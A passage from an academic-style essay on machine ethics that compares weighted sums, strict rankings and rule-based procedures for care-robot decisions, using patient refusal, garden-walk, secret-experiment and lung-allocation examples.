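The plan must also respect autonomy, which Hooker and Kim define as not interfering with other people's plans unless they consent. Dragging someone back from an empty road violates his autonomy, but dragging him out of the path of a car he hasn't noticed does not, because he planned to cross only if no car was coming. Finally, the plan must produce at least as much expected utility as any available alternative that passes the other two tests.

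Hooker and Kim apply the tests to a case in which a patient refuses medicine that would make her slightly more comfortable. They deny that telling the supervisor violates her autonomy, because although she may prefer that nobody be told, that preference is not a plan. The robot would need her informed consent only if telling the supervisor led to the loss of privileges she meant to use, and staff could ask for that consent when she was admitted. In the reminder case, the same reasoning favours Notify, provided that the dose would help her more than being reported would upset her, whereas MedEthEx's rule favours Accept.

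The disagreement is about what counts as a plan. Hooker and Kim consider a patient who plans not to tell the supervisor herself, and observe that the robot's report doesn't interfere with this plan. But she might plan to keep her refusal private, and the report would defeat that plan. Whether autonomy includes this kind of privacy is a moral question, although Hooker and Kim claim to be "calling on human judgment only in matters of fact".

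In *Taking Principles Seriously*, Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) develop the division between principles and facts. Each principle yields a "test proposition" that must be true for a plan to be ethical, and observation shows whether it is true. An ambulance driver who uses the siren whenever it saves time must be able to believe that it would still save time if every ambulance did the same. Evidence about how other drivers would react bears on whether it would. A machine can learn such facts from data without learning its ethics from people's behaviour.

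This is a cleaner use of evidence than treating verdicts as data, but it leaves several choices open. Kim and colleagues say they do not try to defend the particular principles they use. They also allow that one might maximise the utility of the worst-off person instead of total utility. Anyone who applies the utility test also needs a common measure for pain, comfort and privacy, which brings back the problem of trade-off rates.

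The autonomy test also handles risk oddly. In one example, a pedestrian runs in front of a car while another car follows close behind. Failing to brake would violate the pedestrian's autonomy, because the driver can't believe that the pedestrian's plans would survive it. Braking passes the test because the driver can believe that a rear-end collision might be avoided, "even if this is improbable". Braking seems right, but the test would give the same result whether the chance of injuring the other driver was 1% or 95%. Like a lexical priority that applies only when harm is certain, the test gives little protection against harm that is merely likely.

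### Weights on facts instead of duties

Baldi and colleagues reintroduce numbers but assign them to the facts of a case instead of to duties. Their system builds arguments from principles, facts and rules. In their example, a care robot has medicine for a patient who refuses it. In one argument, the principle of beneficence and the risk to her health support the conclusion that the robot should give her the medicine. In another, respect for autonomy and her refusal support the conclusion that it should not. Each argument attacks the principle on which the other depends.

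The risk has a weight of 7, and the refusal has a weight of 9 because the patient is very reluctant. An argument is as strong as the weakest fact it uses. By default, the system returns two consistent solutions, one for each principle. The user can set an "inconsistency budget", which lets the system ignore attacks up to a given strength. With a budget of 7, it finds a third solution that keeps both principles despite the conflict between them. Since 9 is greater than 7, Baldi and colleagues take the result as a slight recommendation against giving the medicine, and a person may override that recommendation.

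They chose this design to avoid weighting the principles in advance. But comparing 9 with 7 treats a point of reluctance as equal to a point of risk, which in effect gives the two principles equal weight. The result also depends heavily on how someone scores the risk. Elsewhere in the paper, a patient with the same severe condition and reduced mental capacity has a risk of 95%. On the ten-point scale that would be 9.5, which would reverse the recommendation.

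The patient's reduced mental capacity also adds to the risk but doesn't weaken her refusal, which is weighted only by how reluctant she is. A badly confused patient who refused loudly would therefore have a stronger claim to autonomy than a clear-headed patient who declined politely, whereas MedEthEx's rule would give the clear-headed patient the stronger claim.

### Whether rules escape the objection

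MedEthEx's rule avoids arbitrary weights because it has none, but its minimums depend on verdicts that someone could reject. The designer was confident that the robot should call the nurse when a missed dose would do severe harm and lose the patient a large benefit. That case has the same scores as the antibiotic case, in which the ethicists' verdict was Accept. If the researchers had trained the program on his verdict instead of the ethicists', they would have lost the verdict that settled the reminder case. Kim and colleagues cite studies in which professional philosophers' judgements were as vulnerable to bias and irrelevant factors as other people's. These studies are better evidence against relying on experts than Hooker and Kim had offered.

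The robot's decision also depends on how each case is scored. If the patient in the reminder case is slightly confused, accepting her refusal scores +1 on autonomy instead of +2. The case then has the same scores as the chemotherapy case, and the robot sends a notification. A doctor can assess how confused she is, but somebody has to decide how much confusion is compatible with a fully autonomous refusal.

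The rule has one advantage over the sum here. It doesn't depend on how far apart the levels are, because its minimums only have to separate one level from the next. Relabelling the ends of the scale as −4 and +4 reversed the equal-weights verdict in the reminder case, but it changes none of the rule's 18 answers.

Outside those 18 cases, the rule can give contradictory results. Suppose a drug would greatly improve a patient's life but has a mild side effect, and her autonomy is not at issue. Withholding the drug scores 1 higher than giving it on non-maleficence and 4 lower on beneficence, which satisfies clause 3. Giving it satisfies clauses 2 and 4, so each action is preferable to the other. Nothing in the cases the program was built for required it to prevent this, because harm and benefit favour the same action in all of them. Liao and colleagues allow for such conflicts in the value-driven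 agent by treating neither action as preferable. This represents the conflict accurately but does not determine what the robot should do.

Defenders of rules can reply that people can at least state a rule, dispute it and amend it. If the patient's daughter asks why the robot didn't call the nurse, the designer can tell her that it accepts refusals from patients who understand their situation and are free of pressure and confusion. She can answer that her mother was confused that morning, or that no robot should accept a refusal that might kill someone. The designer learns from either objection what to check or change. An ethicist who finds a case where the rule gives the wrong verdict can tighten the clause responsible and leave the others alone, whereas a new weight for autonomy may alter verdicts in cases that nobody meant to change.

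This reply works best for short rules. Liao and colleagues need a long sentence to state one of the value-driven agent's ten clauses, and few relatives would understand all ten. People can publish and revise weights too, as the American lung network did.

But a learned clause is derived from cases, unlike a weight of 1.5 that a designer simply picks. The designer can tell the daughter that the robot accepted her mother's refusal because ethicists thought a doctor should accept a dying religious patient's refusal of antibiotics. The daughter may reply that the doctor in that case already knew about the refusal and only had to stop arguing, while her mother's nurse never heard about her mother's refusal.

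## The same conflicts decided by sums, rankings and rules

In the reminder case, an equal-weights sum and a strict ranking that puts non-maleficence first both lead to calling the nurse, while MedEthEx's rule leads to accepting the refusal. Thoughtful people could defend either answer, so the case is a poor test of the three procedures. Two cases with more lopsided scores are better tests.

### A little harm and a large benefit

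A patient recovering from a hip operation asks the care robot to help her walk to the garden. The exercise would greatly speed her recovery but leave her sore for the evening, while staying in bed would slow it. Option A is to keep her in her room, and option B is to help her walk. On non-maleficence, beneficence and autonomy, in that order, A scores (0, −2, −2) and B scores (−1, +2, +2).

With equal weights, B wins by 3 to −4. Under a strict ranking headed by non-maleficence, A wins because it scores 0 on that duty and B scores −1, so the other duties are not considered. A rule against any harm also keeps her indoors. A rule against severe harm allows both A and B, so the designer has to add an instruction such as "otherwise do what the patient asks".

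Nearly everyone would help her to the garden, and the sum gives this right answer without precise weights. With the other two weights at 1, B scores higher as long as non-maleficence weighs less than 8. A designer can follow Ross in treating non-maleficence as more stringent than beneficence and still give it a weight well below 8. With weights of 25, 5 and 1, which reproduce the ranking, A wins with a score of −12 against −13 for B.

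The procedures' results also change at different points. If a better walking frame reduced the soreness, the ranking would still favour A until the soreness fell to zero, and then B. If the walk would cause a serious injury instead of soreness, B would score −2 on non-maleficence. B would still have the higher sum, 2 to −4, but the rule against severe harm would forbid it.

A weighted sum switches from one option to the other where their totals are equal, so a slightly wrong score there leads to a choice that is only slightly worse by the model's own measure. A ranking can switch while the options are still far apart on the lower-ranked duties, as they are here, by 4 points on each. This is an advantage of sums, provided that the weights are roughly right.

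### One grave wrong and many small benefits

Now suppose a hospital could give one patient a dangerous experimental drug without telling her. The results would spare each of $n$ other patients a day of mild nausea. The wrong to her scores −2 on a duty with a weight of 10, and each other patient's benefit scores +1 with a weight of 1. Leaving her alone scores 0, and the experiment scores

$$V = n \times 1 - 2 \times 10 = n - 20.$$

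The sum permits the experiment when there are 20 other patients and favours it when there are 21 or more. A strict ranking that puts the duty not to wrong her first forbids it however many other patients there are.

Raising the weight from 10 to 1,000 would only move the tie to 2,000 patients. *Consequentializing Constraints* holds that anyone who accepts constraints has to take one of two approaches. On what it calls the teleological approach, avoiding a forbidden act is an end that one weighs against other ends, and those other ends could at least in principle make the act permissible. The side-constraint approach rules this out. Any finite weight, however large, belongs to the teleological approach.

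The total also depends on how the designer counts the beneficiaries. On the Andersons' scale, one score can cover everyone an action affects. If the other patients shared a single beneficence score, it could never exceed +2, and the experiment would total at most −18, so the hospital would never run it. The weights are the same under both ways of counting, so someone who read only the list of weights wouldn't know whether the hospital's system protected her.

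A rule against the experiment permits it only when an exception applies. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2011), some deontologists, who hold that certain acts are wrong even when they would do the most good, treat such prohibitions as absolute, as Roman Catholic moral theology has traditionally done with intentionally killing the innocent. Others allow exceptions, especially to avoid a catastrophe. An exception for catastrophes could permit the experiment to stop a deadly epidemic but not to prevent a million days of mild nausea. A weighted sum gives the same result in both cases if the total benefit is the same.

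In *Law, Economics, and Morality*, Zamir and Medina propose stating exceptions mathematically, with threshold functions that determine when enough good is at stake to justify infringing a constraint. The form of the function matters as well as how high it sets the threshold. If the wrong to the patient counts as 2 units, one function might require the benefits to be at least ten times the wrong, and another might require them to exceed it by at least 18 units. Both would permit the experiment once there are 20 beneficiaries. But if the hospital had to wrong two patients in this way, the first function would require 40 beneficiaries and the second only 22. A designer who is sure of the right threshold for one patient therefore still has to choose between the two functions.

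### What each procedure needs

The three procedures compare as follows.

| | Weighted sum | Strict ranking | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the designer has to justify | The weights, the spacing of the scores, and the claim that contributions add | The order, and the claim that no gain on a lower duty makes up for any loss on a higher one | The conditions and exceptions, and what happens when rules conflict or don't apply |
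| Small changes in scores | Totals shift slightly, and the verdict changes only if they were close | A tiny difference on the top duty can reverse the verdict | Nothing changes until a case crosses a line, such as the one between mild and severe harm |
| Explaining a verdict to the person affected | The designer can show the sum but must explain the weights separately | The designer can name the one duty that decided the case | The designer can cite the condition that applied, if the rules are short and the system records them |
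| How errors show | Often only in statistics about many cases | In single cases with absurd results | In cases nobody foresaw, or where two rules conflict |
| Adding a new duty | It needs scores, a weight and a check for double counting | It needs a place in the order, and a high place may leave lower duties idle | It needs new conditions and a check against the existing rules |

Rules have the best reputation for explaining decisions. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020), in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, argue that people won't have good grounds to trust a machine that behaves well but can't explain itself, and that people find logical rules easy to understand. Whether a rule-following system can explain itself depends on how engineers build it. Bench-Capon (2019), in *Ethical Approaches and Autonomous Systems*, describes systems that follow rules because their designers have deleted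 the forbidden actions from the list of options. Such a system keeps no record of the rules, so it can't cite them.

Bench-Capon also thinks that "I obeyed my rules" and "I maximised my expected utility" explain a bad result without excusing it. For example, a motorist may explain clearly that he hit a pedestrian because swerving would have meant driving on the wrong side of the road, but that doesn't excuse him. Similarly, the patient who wanted to go to the garden might understand the explanation based on the ranking and still think it a ridiculous reason for keeping her in bed.

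The fall in lung transplants for patients with blood type O shows how an error in a weighted sum can be found. UNOS, the non-profit organisation that ran the transplant network, reported that three months of monitoring data revealed the fall, which simulations had not predicted. *Impact of the lung allocation system score modification by blood type* (Lyden, 2025) reports an error in the simulation behind the original policy. No patient could have discovered the error from her own score. After the network changed the points, lung-alone transplants for type O rose by 11.6% within three months, according to *Lung Transplants for Blood Type O Increase*, a notice from HRSA, the federal agency that oversees the network.

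Under the old ranking of lung patients by classes, anyone could see an error by comparing two patients on either side of a boundary. Errors in rules can be harder to recognise. Bench-Capon adapts the fable of the ant and the grasshopper, in which the ant follows a rule against feeding those who idled all summer. Suppose the grasshopper has a gun, which the ant's designer never considered, and shoots the ant when it refuses. Someone who judges acts by their consequences would say that the ant chose wrongly, though perhaps excusably, while someone who judges them by the rules would say that it did the right thing. An ant that maximised utility could have died in the same way, since its designer would have overlooked the gun too, but that designer would have to count the result as a mistake.

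New duties are fairly easy to add to a sum. Suppose the robot in the garden case has promised a doctor to keep the patient indoors that day. Keeping the promise scores +2 and breaking it scores −2, with a weight of $v$. With the other weights at 1, the totals become $2v - 4$ for A and $3 - 2v$ for B, so the robot keeps her indoors if $v$ is above 7/4. The designer has to defend one more weight, but the results don't change in cases without a promise. The lung committee similarly added points for candidates whose height makes them hard to match. In a ranking, a duty of fidelity placed at the top would decide every case in which one option kept a promise better than another, even if the promise was trivial.

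### Decisions that suit each procedure

Sums work best for many similar decisions with agreed units and results that can be checked. Lung allocation comes fairly close to meeting these conditions. The network can count deaths and transplants, and UNOS's *New policy to allocate donor lungs takes effect* compares adjusting the weights to turning a dial. But agreement on units doesn't guarantee agreement on weights. OPTN's *Ethical Considerations of Continuous Distribution in Organ Allocation* reports that participants in the 2020 exercise gave survival after a transplant 19.4% of the weight, while the lung committee's members gave it 9.9% that August and 12.9% when they repeated the exercise in October. These figures differ from Miller and Alcorn's.

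Strict priority suits a few grave prohibitions, such as the one against experimenting on patients without their consent. A hospital can nearly always obey it by not running the experiment, so it rarely prevents the hospital from fulfilling other duties.

Rules suit institutions that must publish reasons and hear objections to them. Bench-Capon thinks rule-following machines are adequate for small, well-defined systems whose designer can foresee every situation. For larger but still well-specified problems, such as chess, he recommends machines that maximise utility. Outside such settings, nobody can list all the exceptions to a rule in advance. Legislators therefore use vague terms such as "reasonable cause" and leave courts to apply them, and a hospital with published rules would likewise need someone to interpret them. An institution can also publish a sum. The federal agency HRSA provides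 a guide to calculating the lung score and answers to patients' common questions.

### Constraints first, then a sum

Many designers combine the procedures. Baum and colleagues describe a sequence for a robot that knows all the relevant facts. A "deontic filter" first removes the options that moral principles forbid, and then the robot picks the most useful remaining option, breaking any tie at random. A weighted sum of duties can replace the middle step. With equal weights and a filter against severe harm, this procedure seems to give the right answer in both cases. The robot helps the patient to the garden, and the hospital never runs the secret experiment, whatever the value of $n$.

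The lung system also combines procedures. Apart from some planned exceptions, the match excludes candidates whose blood type is incompatible with the donor's and ranks the rest by score. HRSA says that if two scores are equal, the candidate who has waited longer gets the offer. Waiting time is therefore a lower duty in a lexical ordering, and it should rarely decide an offer because the scores run to decimal places, which makes ties unlikely.

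A designer can also constrain the weights. OPTN describes a method in which a committee first chooses the results it wants, such as the fewest deaths on the waiting list without less efficient placement or wider gaps between blood types. Software then searches for weights that produce those results. The committee has to defend its choice of results instead of each weight, and people may find results easier to judge. But the method relies on accurate simulations, and the original lung score shows what can happen when a simulation contains an error.

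*Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) compares a sum, a constraint and two hybrids in a simulated rescue. A vehicle has orders to save one of five victims on a grid before a deadline, and a norm forbids it to enter hazardous squares. The sum adds 100 for each victim rescued and 50 for each one on board, and subtracts 100 for each death as well as penalties for time and exposure to hazards. Under the simpler hybrid, the vehicle always obeys the norm and, within that limit, diverts to a nearby victim whenever this raises the sum. Under the other, called dutiful, it diverts only if it can also still save its assigned victim.

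Neither hybrid broke the norm on any of 1,000 random maps where hazards took no extra time to cross. The dutiful hybrid saved its assigned victim 81.1% of the time, compared with 50.7% for the simpler one. It also saved more people on average, 1.54 compared with 1.36.

The simpler hybrid's filter left out the duty to keep the commitment to the assigned victim. The experiment doesn't show that commitments belong in the filter instead of the sum, because the sum looked ahead only to the moment when the vehicle picked up the extra victim. It therefore counted 50 points for the pick-up but not the 100 points lost if the assigned victim died later. If the sum had looked far enough ahead, an additional constraint could hardly have raised the number of people saved, since constraints only remove options. It would have been fairer to compare the filter with a sum that gave the commitment its own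 weight, but none of the five agents in the study used one.

The same maps show that a constraint can make an agent fail at its task. An agent that followed orders and ignored the norm saved its assigned victim every time. One that also obeyed the norm failed on 189 of the 1,000 maps, although crossing a hazard did no harm in that version of the simulation. When each hazardous square took five extra units of time to cross, obeying the norm raised the success rate from 72.6% to 81.3%. Anyone who writes a constraint into a filter needs to know whether it still serves a purpose where the machine will work.

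Filters can also exclude every option. Suppose two constraints rank equally, one against any harm and one against seriously overriding a patient's wishes. In the garden case, B breaks the first and A breaks the second, so neither option is left. Baum and colleagues say that principles of equal rank must always leave at least one option if the robot is to keep operating, but they don't say what it should do otherwise. They mention a more permissive filter that passes any option allowed by at least one principle. Both options would then pass, and the sum would select B despite the constraint against harm.

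Often the robot doesn't know whether a constraint applies. In Baum and colleagues' hospital, patients call the robot without saying how urgent their requests are, because they might otherwise claim the highest priority every time. A filter that requires the robot to answer urgent requests needs this information. *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (2023) holds that no benefit can outweigh a forbidden state, but only where outcomes are certain. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025), which concerns machines that learn from rewards, filters out actions that are likely to violate a constraint. It can give every moral goal a reward of 1, because a partial ranking of reasons handles the trade-offs between obligations. The designer has to justify that ranking and decide how likely a violation must be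 before the filter removes an action.

The sum still needs weights to choose among the options that pass the filter. In the reminder case, a filter against severe harm removes no options, because the missed dose would do only mild harm. The robot with an autonomy weight of 1.2 still calls the nurse, and the one with a weight of 1.5 still doesn't.
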